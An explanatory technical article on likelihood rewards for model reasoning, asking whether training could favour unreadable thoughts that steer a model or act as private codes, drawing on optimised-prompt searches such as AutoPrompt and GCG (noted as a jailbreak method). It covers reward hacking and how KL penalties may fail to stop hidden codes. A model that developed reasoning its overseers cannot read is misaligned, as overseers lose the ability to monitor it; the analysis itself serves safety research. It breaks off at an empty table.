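# Unreadable optimised prompts and what they suggest about thoughts rewarded for raising likelihood

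## Rewarding thoughts for the text they help predict

A large language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Two lines of research use these probabilities. In one, researchers run automatic searches for short prompts that make a chosen output more likely, and the searches often return strings that no person can read. In the other, developers train a model to write down some thinking before it answers, and they reward the thinking according to the probability a model assigns to a known answer after reading it. Unreadable thinking might make an answer more likely, just as unreadable prompts can, and the training would then reward it. Whether this is a realistic worry depends first on exactly what the reward measures.

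### Tokens, nats and perplexity

Language models handle text as tokens: words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each position the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, and these sum to one. To generate text, a program draws a token from this distribution, appends it and runs the model again. Scoring a text that already exists takes no drawing at all. The program feeds the text in and notes the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The probability of the whole text is the product of these numbers:

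$$P(a^* \mid q, z) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(a^*_t \mid q, z, a^*_{<t})$$

Here $q$ is a question and $z$ is the thought, the text that a model writes before its answer (many papers call it a chain of thought). The target text $a^*$ is the known answer or continuation, with $n$ tokens. The scoring model computes the probability of the target given the thought. It may be a frozen copy, but in most of the methods below it is the model being trained.

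Products of many small numbers shrink quickly, so researchers usually take the natural logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. The unit is the nat, and a gain of one nat multiplies the probability by about 2.72. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, also interpret the target's negative log-probability as the number of nats an efficient code needs to record the target for someone who already has the thought, so a helpful thought shortens the message.

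Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 5 means the text was about as hard for the model to predict as a series of picks among five equally likely options. Perplexity is low for ordinary prose and very high for a random jumble.

### Reinforcing the better thoughts

Ordinary text rarely comes with the thinking that led to it, so a developer usually has no correct thought for the model to imitate. Reinforcement learning gets round this. For each question the model samples several thoughts, a program scores each one, and an update to the model's weights makes the thoughts that scored above the group's average more probable and the others less so. With $G$ thoughts and rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, a common measure of "above average" is the advantage:

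$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

The update moves the weights in the direction that raises the log-probability of thought $i$, by an amount proportional to $A_i$. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular variant, subtracts the whole group's mean reward from each reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026, in their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*).

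Usually, the model writes a thought and an answer, and a checking program gives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. This works for mathematics and code. In *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that it does not extend naturally to chemistry, law or medicine, where no simple program can check whether an answer is correct. Their method, VeriFree, needs only a reference answer. The model writes a thought, the program places the reference answer directly after it in place of the model's own answer, and the reward is the probability that the model gives to the reference answer.

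### The likelihood rewards

VeriFree is one of a family. A likelihood reward is any reward equal to the probability of the target text given the question and the thought, or computed from it. The most direct member is the log-probability:

$$R = \log P(a^* \mid q, z)$$

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compare it with several relatives. Dividing by the number of tokens gives the per-token average:

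$$R = \frac{1}{n} \log P(a^* \mid q, z)$$

This stops questions with long targets from dominating the training, but it leaves the ranking of thoughts on any one question unchanged. VeriFree drops the logarithm and uses the plain probability:

$$R = P(a^* \mid q, z)$$

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, average the token probabilities instead of multiplying them:

$$R = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} P(a^*_t \mid q, z, a^*_{<t})$$

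The reason given for averaging token probabilities instead of multiplying them is that a product is too sensitive to single tokens. If the three tokens of a target have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 after one thought and 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9 after another, the products differ by a factor of five, while the averages are 0.54 and 0.55. A synonym in the first position could easily cause such a difference.

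Other methods reward a gain over some baseline. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, train on ordinary documents. The model writes a thought before the next token, and the reward is the log-probability of that token with the thought minus its log-probability without one, the latter taken from a slowly updated copy of the model:

$$R = \log P(a^* \mid q, z) - \log \bar{P}(a^* \mid q)$$

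This is positive exactly when the thinking model gives the token a higher probability than the copy that did not think. Viteri and colleagues compare the thought with one written by the untrained model. They also hide the question from the scoring model, so it must predict the answer from the thought alone. *Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024), an early example of the family, subtracts a baseline averaged over the thoughts sampled at the same point in the text.

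Hatamizadeh and colleagues let the copy that computes their baseline lag behind the model, partly to limit reward hacking, which means earning reward without the behaviour that the designers wanted. But the baseline score is the same for every thought sampled at a given point in the text, so it cancels when the update compares each thought with its group's average. Which thoughts the training favours then depends on $\log P(a^* \mid q, z)$ alone. Yu and colleagues' version is an exception because they subtract the score without a thought and then cut the result off at zero, so all thoughts that do worse than no thought get the same reward.

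In an invented example, the question is how many apples are in 17 crates if each crate holds 24, and the target is "408 apples", which we can treat as two tokens. One sampled thought is "17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, so add 340 and 68". Another is "That is a lot of crates, so the number must be large".

| | Thought with working | Vague thought | No thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "408" | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
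| Probability of "apples" after "408" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Plain probability | 0.72 | 0.045 | 0.034 |
| Log-probability (nats) | −0.33 | −3.10 | −3.38 |
| Log-probability per token | −0.16 | −1.55 | −1.69 |
| Average token probability | 0.85 | 0.475 | 0.445 |
| Gain over no thought (nats) | 3.05 | 0.28 | 0 |

The working scores higher than the vague thought on every reward. If these are the only two thoughts in the group, their advantages under the log-probability reward are +2.77 for the working and −2.77 for the vague thought. The update makes the vague thought less probable because the working scored higher, even though the vague thought scored 0.28 nats better than no thought.

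Several of these methods also train the model to write the target after its own thought, and the choice of reward affects how strongly they do so. VeriFree weights this training by the probability of the target, so it has little effect after a thought that makes the target unlikely. Zhou and colleagues object that two earlier log-probability methods apply it at full strength regardless of the thought. If a thought concludes that there are 7 apples and the reference answer is 6, the training still pushes the model to say 6. They suspect that this teaches the model to give answers that don't match its reasoning, though they didn't test that mechanism separately.

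### The link to rewards for correct answers

The plain-probability reward has a close tie to the older right-or-wrong reward. Suppose that exactly one answer string counts as correct, and that the checker pays 1 for that string and 0 for anything else. After a given thought, the model draws an answer $a$ with probability $P(a \mid q, z)$. The expected reward is the sum, over all possible answers, of the probability of each answer times its pay, and only one term of that sum survives:

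$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{a = a^*\}\big] = \sum_{a} P(a \mid q, z)\, \mathbf{1}\{a = a^*\} = P(a^* \mid q, z)$$

In the crates example, a model that has read the working would write exactly "408 apples" in 72% of attempts, so a checker would give an average reward of 0.72, while VeriFree gives 0.72 every time. Zhou and colleagues prove that this makes the training signal no noisier, and generally less noisy, because the reward no longer depends on which answer the model happens to produce.

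Because of the identity, evidence from models rewarded for correct answers is relevant to likelihood rewards. A right-or-wrong reward also depends on the thought only through the answers that follow it. If an unreadable thought made the correct answer more likely, a checker would, on average, give it the same reward as VeriFree.

It has limits, though. Many questions have several acceptable answers, and a sensible checker would accept "408" without the fruit. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such rewards, notes that they under-credit correct paraphrases, because they use the probability of a single reference string. The logarithm is a larger complication. For a single question, it never changes which of two thoughts ranks higher, but it changes the size of the difference in reward. A thought that raises the target's probability from 0.001 to 0.01 gains 2.3 nats, but only 0.009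 under the plain probability. Kwiatkowski and colleagues explain that the plain probability therefore gives almost no training signal when the target starts out very improbable, as any long free-form answer does. So the evidence from correctness training applies most directly to short answers and plain probabilities. With long targets scored in nats, a thought can receive a large reward for making an improbable text slightly less improbable, an improvement that a right-or-wrong reward would almost never reflect.

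### Reasoning, steering and copying

The formulas for likelihood rewards include the thought only as text the scoring model has read, and no term measures whether its steps are valid or whether it is language at all. If a jumble of word fragments also raised the probability of "408" to 0.80 and "apples" to 0.90, its column in the table would be identical to the column for the working. Developers still tend to treat a likelihood reward as a measure of reasoning. Yu and colleagues take the probability of the reference answer as the model's own evaluation of how well the reasoning leads to that answer. *GeneralThinker* (2026), which uses the log-probability, describes it as a measure of "how well a generated reasoning prefix supports the ground-truth answer".

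Optimised prompts, meaning strings that an automatic search has found for their effect on a model's output, show that jumbles can have large effects. One of the best-known reads:

> Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either

*RLPROMPT* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used reinforcement learning to find prompts that make a model rewrite a sentence with a different sentiment. The unconstrained prompts had an average perplexity of about 254,000 under GPT-2. Restricting the search to fluent text lowered the average to 82, but those prompts worked much less well. The search rewarded prompts for keeping the sentence's content and matching the new style, so the example shows what unreadable text can do to a model but not what a likelihood reward would select.

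A closer match comes from Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, who let a model answer an ordinary prompt many times and then searched, token by token, for another prompt $p$ that made those answers $d_1, \dots, d_m$ as likely as possible:

$$\max_p \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log P(d_i \mid p)$$

The search uses the log-probability reward, with a prompt in place of the question and the thought. For the original prompt "Describe the star formation process.", it returned "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect". A reader can recognise the mention of stars in this, but not the request to describe how they form.

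Such a string, used in place of a thought, would be steering the scoring model. Steering here means raising the target's probability by shifting the model's internal state (the numbers it computes as it reads) without supplying steps or facts from which the target follows. Reasoning supplies such steps or facts, so anyone who can add, or a different language model, can get from "340 and 68" to 408. A thought can also earn the reward by containing the target, though Viteri and colleagues prevent this in some experiments by making the thought too short to hold it.

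Steering can have a small effect. In the crates example, a string that only made the model more confident of the expected format might raise the probability of "apples" from 0.85 to 0.99, a gain of 0.15 nats without any arithmetic. The same string would probably help with every other question about apples. Steering is input-independent when a string has much the same effect whatever the question. Gains this small could still matter when the thoughts in a group score nearly alike, because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards and so enlarges small differences. *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration* (2026) reports that answer probabilities become worse at distinguishing thoughts as the thoughts get longer. Differences in reasoning may therefore have less influence on the rewards for longer thoughts, but the finding doesn't show that steering determines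 those rewards instead.

A thought's readability doesn't determine whether it steers. "This is an easy sum and the answer is a whole number of apples" is plain English and mostly steers. A dense private shorthand might contain every step of the multiplication even though no fluent reader could recover a meaning from it. So seeing that a thought in a training log is garbled or fluent is not enough to tell whether it steers.

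## How far the two optimisation problems are the same

The search for what Melamed and colleagues call an "evil twin" chooses a prompt $p$ for a set of documents $d_i$, while training on the log-probability reward chooses the weights $\theta$ of the model that writes the thoughts:

$$\max_p \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log P(d_i \mid p)$$

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(q,a^*)} \, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid q)} \big[ \log P(a^* \mid q, z) \big]$$

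The lower formula averages over the training questions and over the thoughts the model samples for each question. For one question and a fixed scoring model, the best thought is the $z$ with the highest $\log P(a^* \mid q, z)$, and finding it is the same problem as prompt search with a single document. Neither formula has a term for readability. Melamed and colleagues add a fluency penalty only in a variant of their search.

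The problems are also the same if the model writes the same string $s$ after every question. The training objective is then the average of $\log P(a^* \mid q, s)$ over the questions, so training is a search for one good prompt to append to all of them. Whether training would lead the model to do this depends on how much reward such a string could get compared with a thought written for the question, and on whether training could find the string.

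### The number of possible strings

GPT-2, the model behind several prompt experiments, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The number of five-token strings is therefore

$$50{,}257^5 \approx 3.2 \times 10^{23}$$

Nobody can try all the possible strings, and almost all of them are unreadable. This would imply that the best string is probably unreadable only if a string's reward had nothing to do with its meaning. For example, if "408" is a single token, only about one five-token string in 10,000 contains it, but the best string for the question about 17 crates of 24 apples very likely does. A language model learned its predictions from readable text, so readable strings have a large advantage despite being rare.

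A space this large does make it more likely that some string works well by luck. If the effects of unreadable strings vary widely, the best of $10^{23}$ could be far better than a typical one. Experiments are needed to measure how widely they vary.

### Writing without the answer

A prompt search uses the target text directly in its computation. Melamed and colleagues used 100 documents for each prompt, and at every step their program estimated how changing a token would affect the probability of those documents, so the resulting string can be specific to those documents.

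A model writes a thought from the question alone. The target affects the model afterwards, through the reward. On a new question, the model can't fit a string to the target unless it can already work out the target, at least internally. It can still write a string that helps on average across many targets, which is input-independent steering.

For example, suppose 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions have the answer "yes", and the scoring model initially gives each answer a probability of 0.5. A string that raises "yes" to 0.8 whatever the question gains 0.47 nats when the answer is "yes" and loses 0.92 when it is "no", for an average gain of 0.19 nats. Raising "yes" to 0.99 would lose 0.24 nats on average, because the logarithm heavily penalises confident mistakes. Under the plain-probability reward, the same change would increase the reward, because the average probability of the right answer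 would rise from 0.50 to 0.79.

Deng and colleagues warn that if the reward in prompt search is the probability of the correct label, the search may find prompts that make one class very likely for any input. In their classification experiments, they therefore rewarded the margin in probability between the correct label and the most likely wrong one, and multiplied it by a large number whenever the prediction was correct.

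Repeated training on the same questions weakens the separation between author and answer, because the model's weights can come to store some of the answers. A thought could then draw on an answer that the question alone wouldn't have revealed.

### One string for many questions

An optimised prompt usually has to work for many inputs. In Deng and colleagues' classification tasks, for instance, one short prompt accompanies every sentence the model classifies, though their method can also produce a different prompt for each input. The working for one input can't serve as a shared prompt, because its steps are useless for the next input. The optimiser therefore compares an unreadable prompt only with other general-purpose strings, such as instructions.

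In the crates question, the working "17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68" scored 2.77 nats better than a vague remark, and any other thought has to be compared with that working. A steering string that gains 0.15 nats by making the word "apples" more certain would score much worse if it replaced the working. So the success of unreadable prompts against readable instructions is weak evidence that unreadable thoughts would score better than reasoning.

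Unreadable optimised prompts are better evidence about unreadable text added to reasoning than about unreadable text that replaces it. A thought can contain the working followed by a string that steers the model towards the target, and both can raise the target's likelihood. Steering also has less competition from reasoning where reasoning helps little, which may be the case when the target is a long passage of prose that no short calculation could predict.

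### Jumping to a string and sampling it

Melamed and colleagues search with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method from research on attacks against language models. For each position in the prompt, the program uses a gradient to estimate how the target's probability would change if each token in the vocabulary were placed there. It then tries promising swaps, whether or not a language model would ever have written the new token.

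Reinforcement learning has no such estimate. A thought affects the update only if the model samples it, and a model that starts out writing fluently almost never samples jumbled text. Deng and colleagues did get unreadable prompts from reinforcement learning, but they trained a small new layer inside a frozen language model, so their starting point may not have resembled the fluent model that developers train to write thoughts.

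### When the scoring model learns too

In both prompt searches, the model that reads the string is frozen, so a given string always has the same effect on its predictions. Viteri and colleagues, like most who use likelihood rewards, use the same weights to write the thoughts and to predict the answers from them, so the reward for a given thought changes during training.

The gradient makes this explicit. Write the expected reward for one question as a sum over thoughts:

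$$J(\theta) = \sum_z P_\theta(z \mid q)\, R_\theta(z), \qquad R_\theta(z) = \log P_\theta(a^* \mid q, z)$$

The weights appear in both factors, so the product rule gives two terms. Since $\nabla P = P \, \nabla \log P$, the result is again an average over sampled thoughts:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{z} \Big[ \underbrace{R_\theta(z)\, \nabla \log P_\theta(z \mid q)}_{\text{reinforcement}} + \underbrace{\nabla \log P_\theta(a^* \mid q, z)}_{\text{supervised}} \Big]$$

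The reinforcement term makes high-scoring thoughts more probable. The supervised term leaves the thought as it is and trains the model to predict the target after it. Kwiatkowski and colleagues liken the supervised term to ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce known answers.

In the yes-or-no example, the supervised term trains the model to say "yes" 80% of the time after any thought. Once the model has learned this, a string that used to raise the probability of "yes" from 0.5 to 0.8 no longer raises it. Thoughts with and without the string then score alike, so the reinforcement term stops favouring the string. The model is likely to learn the 80% rate before it learns to produce the string, because the supervised term acts on every sampled thought, whereas the string is reinforced only when a sampled thought contains it. The same reasoning applies to any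 input-independent shift that the weights can learn, including a shift towards an expected format.

This protection is absent when the scoring model is frozen or when the developer drops the supervised term. Viteri and colleagues give the two terms equal weight, but they also tried training without the supervised one. Average accuracy over five sets of questions fell from 66.6% to 62.0%, although accuracy on grade-school word problems rose from 57.1% to 62.2%. A developer could therefore reasonably leave the term out, and training would still reward a steering string.

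Joint training can also turn an odd token into a private code for the answer, which a frozen scoring model would make less likely. Suppose that the thoughts before "yes" answers happen to contain a certain odd token slightly more often than other thoughts do. The supervised term trains the model to associate this token with "yes". Writing the token when the answer is "yes" then increases the reward, so the reinforcement term makes the model do it more often. This is closer to copying the target than to steering, since the token carries information about the particular question, but it would be just as unreadable.

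### What a KL penalty permits

Many developers add a KL penalty to keep the trained model close to a reference model, usually a copy from before the training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much more probable the trained model's own texts are under the trained model than under the reference model $P_0$, on average and in nats:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_\theta \,\|\, P_0) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P_\theta}\left[\log \frac{P_\theta(z \mid q)}{P_0(z \mid q)}\right]$$

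With a penalty of weight $b$, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim P_\theta}[R(z)] - b\, \mathrm{KL}(P_\theta \,\|\, P_0)$$

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, compare the best possible outcomes with and without the penalty. Without it, the ideal model puts all its probability on the single string with the highest reward, however strange. With it, and with a fixed reward, the ideal model is

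$$P^*(z \mid q) = \frac{1}{Z}\, P_0(z \mid q)\, e^{R(z)/b}$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) also sets out, takes only a few lines. Put the reward and the penalty inside one average, then substitute $P^*$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim P_\theta}\left[R(z) - b \log \frac{P_\theta(z \mid q)}{P_0(z \mid q)}\right] = b \log Z - b\, \mathrm{KL}(P_\theta \,\|\, P^*)$$

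The term $b \log Z$ does not depend on the trained model. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when $P_\theta = P^*$.

Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The interpretation is especially neat for a log-probability reward with the reference model as the frozen scoring model, because

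$$e^{R(z)/b} = P_0(a^* \mid q, z)^{1/b}$$

With $b = 1$, $P^*$ is, by Bayes' rule, exactly the reference model's distribution over thoughts given that this answer follows. With $b = 0.001$, the answer counts as if it had been observed 1,000 times, so even a small increase in its probability outweighs a large drop in the thought's probability under the reference model.

Deng and colleagues' sentiment prompts give a rough idea of the amounts. They had five tokens each, so at their average perplexities of 254,000 without a fluency constraint and 82 with one, the total costs in nats are

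$$5 \ln 254{,}000 \approx 62 \qquad\qquad 5 \ln 82 \approx 22$$

Suppose that a thought could end in either of two such strings. Under $P^*$, the unreadable string $u$ is more probable than the fluent string $f$ when

$$R(u) - R(f) > b\,\big[\log P_0(f \mid q) - \log P_0(u \mid q)\big] \approx 40\, b$$

| Penalty weight $b$ | Extra reward the unreadable string needs (nats) | Same, as a factor in the target's probability |
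|---|---|---|
| 0 | any amount | any amount |
| 0.001 | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| 0.01 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 56 |

At a weight of 0.001, the reward gained from a string that raised the probability of "apples" from 0.85 to 0.99 would be nearly four times the amount needed. At 0.1, it would be far too small. If the reward were the plain probability, a weight of 0.1 would rule out the unreadable string altogether, since rewards could differ by at most 1.

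These figures are only illustrative. GPT-2 scored each prompt on its own, and a reference model scoring text in the middle of a thought would give different perplexities. The perplexities of the unconstrained prompts also varied greatly, with a standard deviation of 238,000. For a prompt one standard deviation below the average, the penalty would be about 48 nats instead of 62, which would lower the thresholds by roughly a third.

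### How real runs apply the penalty

The reported weight on the KL penalty isn't enough to determine which row of the table applies. Kwiatkowski and colleagues used 0.001 on mathematics questions with short answers, and no KL penalty in their main runs with long answers. They subtract a group average from each reward but don't divide by the spread, so a log-probability reward stays in nats. They don't specify whether the penalty is summed or averaged over a thought's tokens. If a run averaged only the penalty, a weight of 0.001 on a 300-token thought would shrink to about 0.000003 per token, and 0.0001 nats of extra reward would be enough to offset the penalty on five unreadable tokens.

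Viteri and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.1, but they divided the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation $\sigma$, so the effective weight in nats is $0.1\sigma$. If the thoughts in a batch differ by about 1 nat, the unreadable string needs 4 nats to offset the penalty. If they differ by only 0.1, it needs 0.4, so the penalty weakens as the thoughts become closer in value.

Viteri and colleagues argue that the penalty discourages hidden codes, because an idiosyncratic thought is improbable under the frozen model. The penalty does discourage codes made of improbable text, by an amount that depends on $\sigma$, but a code hidden in ordinary words would incur very little penalty.

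How a program estimates the penalty also matters. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) explains that computing the exact divergence over all possible texts is infeasible, so programs estimate it from the sampled tokens. Subtracting the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities from the reward gives the correct gradient on average. Putting the same log-ratio in the loss (the quantity the training program directly minimises) gives a gradient that averages to zero, which amounts to no penalty. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) reports an experiment in which a common but incorrect estimate failed to restrain an 8-billion-parameter model, whatever weight the penalty was given.

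GRPO usually puts a different estimate of the penalty in the loss. Shah and colleagues show that it acts like a penalty with the two models' roles reversed, which averages at each token over what the reference model would write. This penalty depends much less on how improbable a token was under the reference model. Suppose the choice is between one odd token, with a reference probability of 1 in 254,000, and ordinary alternatives that all earn the same reward. Under the standard penalty, the odd token reaches a probability of one half when its reward advantage is about $12.4b$. Under the reversed penalty, an advantage of about $2b$ is enough, and the figure would be hardly any higher if the token were a thousand times rarer. The reversed penalty still discourages giving the odd token all the probability, because it becomes infinite if the trained model gives zero probability to anything the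 reference model might write.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues set up their penalty as in GRPO, so the formula for $P^*$ may describe their runs poorly. Developers also have a reason to keep penalties weak. When Shah and colleagues trained two models on mathematics with penalty weights from 0.05 to 1, the models performed better at the lower weights.

### Why sampling is the larger barrier

The formula for $P^*$ gives the best possible distribution, which training may never reach. A string with a log-probability of −62 nats under the reference model has a probability of about $10^{-27}$. Picking five tokens uniformly at random from the vocabulary would produce it sooner than sampling from the reference model, after about $3 \times 10^{23}$ tries, because GPT-2 gives the string a lower probability than uniform sampling does.

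Each training step in Kwiatkowski and colleagues' larger-group runs uses 8 questions, with 32 thoughts per question. If the thoughts average 300 tokens, 10,000 steps would produce about 770 million token positions. Under the reference model's probabilities, the chance of that particular unreadable string appearing anywhere in them is less than one in $10^{18}$. For a fluent string with a negative log-probability of 22 nats, the chance is about one in five.

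Training would succeed with any useful unreadable string, so the risk is greater than the chance of sampling one particular string. But at most $3.2 \times 10^{23}$ five-token strings exist, and if each unreadable one has a probability of $10^{-27}$ or less, together they make up at most about 0.03% of what the reference model writes. A long run might contain many thousands of such passages, almost all different. An update after one useful passage would raise its log-probability only slightly, but it would need to rise by tens of nats before the model was likely to write that passage again.

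A weak KL penalty therefore does little to prevent unreadable strings. Early in training, the main obstacle to them is that a fluent model doesn't produce the same one often enough to learn from it.

### Reaching an improbable string in small steps

The calculation assumes that all five tokens must appear at once. If each odd token were useful by itself, the model could learn them one at a time. A single token with a reference probability of 1 in 254,000 would turn up about 3,000 times in the 770 million positions. Once training had made it common, the model could sample a second odd token beside it, and then a third. Finding all five this way would take on the order of a million positions, instead of $10^{27}$.

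This route requires every intermediate string to receive a higher reward than the one before it. GCG gives some reason to think that such paths exist, since it also builds its strings by changing individual tokens. But GCG can compare many candidate swaps on the same target, whereas reinforcement learning has to detect a token's benefit among all the other differences between thoughts. If those differences have a standard deviation of 1 nat, a token with a benefit of 0.04 nats must appear 625 times before the standard error falls to the size of the benefit. At a rate of 1 in 254,000, that takes about 160 million positions. Five such tokens would take the entire run, unless each became more common as training began to favour it.

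A reference model may assign a higher probability to odd tokens when the preceding text is already garbled, so later odd tokens would incur a smaller penalty. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) distinguishes two ways of computing this penalty. A sequence-level penalty attributes to each token the divergence of everything that follows, which discourages a first odd token that leads to others. A token-level penalty counts only the divergence at the token itself.

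Some developers also replace the reference model with the current one from time to time, a practice that Shah and colleagues mention as a way to recover performance lost to the penalty. The penalty then restrains only the drift since the last replacement. If each of $n$ rounds reached its optimum with the same fixed reward, the final distribution would be

$$P_n(z \mid q) \propto P_0(z \mid q)\, e^{nR(z)/b}$$

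Ten rounds with a weight of 0.1 would have the same result as one round with a weight of 0.01, and the extra reward that the unreadable string needs would fall from 4 nats to 0.4.

Stopping training early also limits drift. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a set KL distance from its starting point. So for gradual drift, the length of a run may matter as much as the penalty's weight.

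Thoughts could also become unreadable through abbreviation. "So add 340 and 68" might shorten to "add 340 68" and later to "340 68", with each version only slightly less probable than the last and just as useful to the scoring model. Rarity and a weak penalty would do little to prevent this. After enough such changes, a reader might be unable to follow the thought, even though it still contained the numbers that add up to 408.

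## Unreadable prompts found by gradient-guided token search

A gradient-guided search can place any token at any position, however rare the resulting text. Experiments with such searches therefore show how far unreadable text can raise a target's likelihood. Some also show whether the text draws out knowledge the model already has or only steers the model toward the target.

### Searching for prompts that recall facts

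*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi et al., 2020) tried the idea on a harmless task, recalling facts. It tested BERT, an early language model that predicts a hidden word from the text on both sides of it, on LAMA, a benchmark of facts in 41 categories such as birthplace and citizenship. Each category has a hand-written sentence with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___". BERT gets a fact right if it gives the correct word the highest probability. AutoPrompt keeps the subject's name and the gap, and puts five or seven tokens found by the search between them. Every subject in a category gets the same tokens.

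The search starts from placeholder tokens and replaces them one at a time. BERT represents each token as a list of numbers, its embedding. For a batch of known facts, the program computes a gradient: the rate at which the log-probability of the correct answers changes as each number in an embedding changes. If $e_j$ is the embedding of the token now at position $j$, and $e_w$ is the embedding of a possible replacement $w$, the estimated gain from the swap is

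$$\Delta_w \approx (e_w - e_j)^\top \, \nabla_{e_j} \log P(a^* \mid p)$$

One forward and one backward pass through the model are enough to estimate the gain for every token in the vocabulary. The estimates are rough, because a gradient describes small changes and replacing a token is a large one. The program therefore runs the model with each of the highest-ranked tokens in place and keeps the one that makes the correct answers most likely on a separate batch of facts. It repeats this many times and returns the prompt that did best on facts held back from the search.

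The estimate comes from HotFlip, a method that Ebrahimi and colleagues published in 2018 for making text classifiers fail. According to Melamed and colleagues, HotFlip makes the swap with the highest estimate, whereas AutoPrompt tests several candidates.

### How much of the gain is knowledge

AutoPrompt's best strings got 43.3% of the facts right, compared with 31.1% for the hand-written prompts. Other readable prompts can also improve on the hand-written ones. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) collected alternative wordings by mining text and paraphrasing. Their best single prompts got 34.1% right, and combining several prompts for each category raised this to 39.6%, which is 3.7 points below AutoPrompt's unreadable strings.

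These averages hide large differences between categories. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, tested AutoPrompt's published five-token strings again:

| Category | Hand-written (% correct) | Mined or paraphrased (% correct) | AutoPrompt (% correct) | AutoPrompt's string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | 0.0 | 41.5 | 45.8 | m³ badminton pieces internationally representing |
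| Position in a sports team | 0.5 | 23.7 | 41.7 | played colors skier ↔ defensive |
| Office held | 8.0 | 16.1 | 27.2 | explorers voting municipal → consecrated |
| Capital of | 73.8 | 67.8 | 56.2 | boasts native territory traditionally called |

For citizenship, the hand-written prompt was the awkward "X is ___ citizen". BERT tended to fill the gap with words such as "Danish", while the benchmark's answers are country names. The plain rewording "X is a citizen of ___" recovers most of AutoPrompt's gain. For capitals, where the hand-written sentence was already clear, AutoPrompt's string did much worse than that sentence.

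The strings for sports positions and offices mostly push BERT towards a single answer, whoever the person is. With the sports string, BERT answered "midfielder" for more than 95% of the players, and with the string for offices it answered "bishop" every time. About 27% of the people in that category were bishops, so a prompt that ignored the person could be more than three times as accurate as the hand-written one. Shin and colleagues had tried to prevent this by banning proper nouns and the training answers from the strings, but the search found other tokens with the same effect.

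To measure how common this was, Zhong and colleagues counted a fact as guessable from patterns in the training facts if any of three simple models predicted it. One model used only the words in the subject's name. The other two were copies of BERT, retrained after the researchers had randomised the embeddings in one and all the weights in the other. AutoPrompt raised accuracy from 41.5% to 68.2% on the 10,546 guessable facts, but only from 24.3% to 26.7% on the other 23,493. If every fact counts equally, about five-sixths of the gain came from the guessable facts. For sports positions, the string got all 397 guessable facts right and the remaining 555 wrong.

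Some of the gain on guessable facts could still be real recall, since the model may also know some of those facts. But the experiment shows that when some answers are much more common than others, a search for likely answers can find prompts that steer the model the same way whatever the input.

Readable prompts can do this too. One mined prompt for offices, "X has the position of a ___", differs from the hand-written version only by the word "a". Adding that word raised the share of "bishop" answers from 9.5% to 50.9%.

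AutoPrompt also improved the classification of film reviews as positive or negative, a task where always giving the same answer would be right about half the time. RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, reached 91.4% accuracy with the string "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" and 85.2% with the hand-written prompt "this movie was". But the answer words also differed. The hand-written prompt counted only "fantastic" as positive and "terrible" as negative, while AutoPrompt could choose up to five answer words for each side. Shin and colleagues found that going from one answer word to three added about ten points for RoBERTa, and that the length of the string made little difference. The answer words might therefore explain the whole improvement.

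### Swaps at every position

Zou and colleagues introduced GCG in 2023 to find strings that make safety-trained models answer requests they would otherwise refuse. It is a successor to AutoPrompt, which tests candidates for one position at a time. GCG tests a random set of promising swaps drawn from all positions and keeps the best one.

Melamed and colleagues applied GCG to ordinary instructions in their study of "evil twins". They took 100 random prompts from Alpaca, a collection of instructions for training chat models. Vicuna-7B, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters, wrote 100 documents for each prompt. To get readable prompts for comparison, they asked GPT-4, a commercial model from OpenAI, to read the documents and suggest five short prompts that could have produced them. They started GCG either from arbitrary tokens (a cold start) or from one of GPT-4's suggestions (a warm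 start).

The score for a new prompt $p$ is its divergence from the original prompt $p^*$, estimated from the documents $d_1, \dots, d_m$:

$$D(p^* \| p) \approx \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \big[ \log P(d_i \mid p^*) - \log P(d_i \mid p) \big]$$

This is the average number of nats that a document loses when the new prompt replaces the original, so lower is better. Three of the results, with divergences in brackets, were:

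| Original prompt | GPT-4's suggestion | String from GCG |
|---|---|---|
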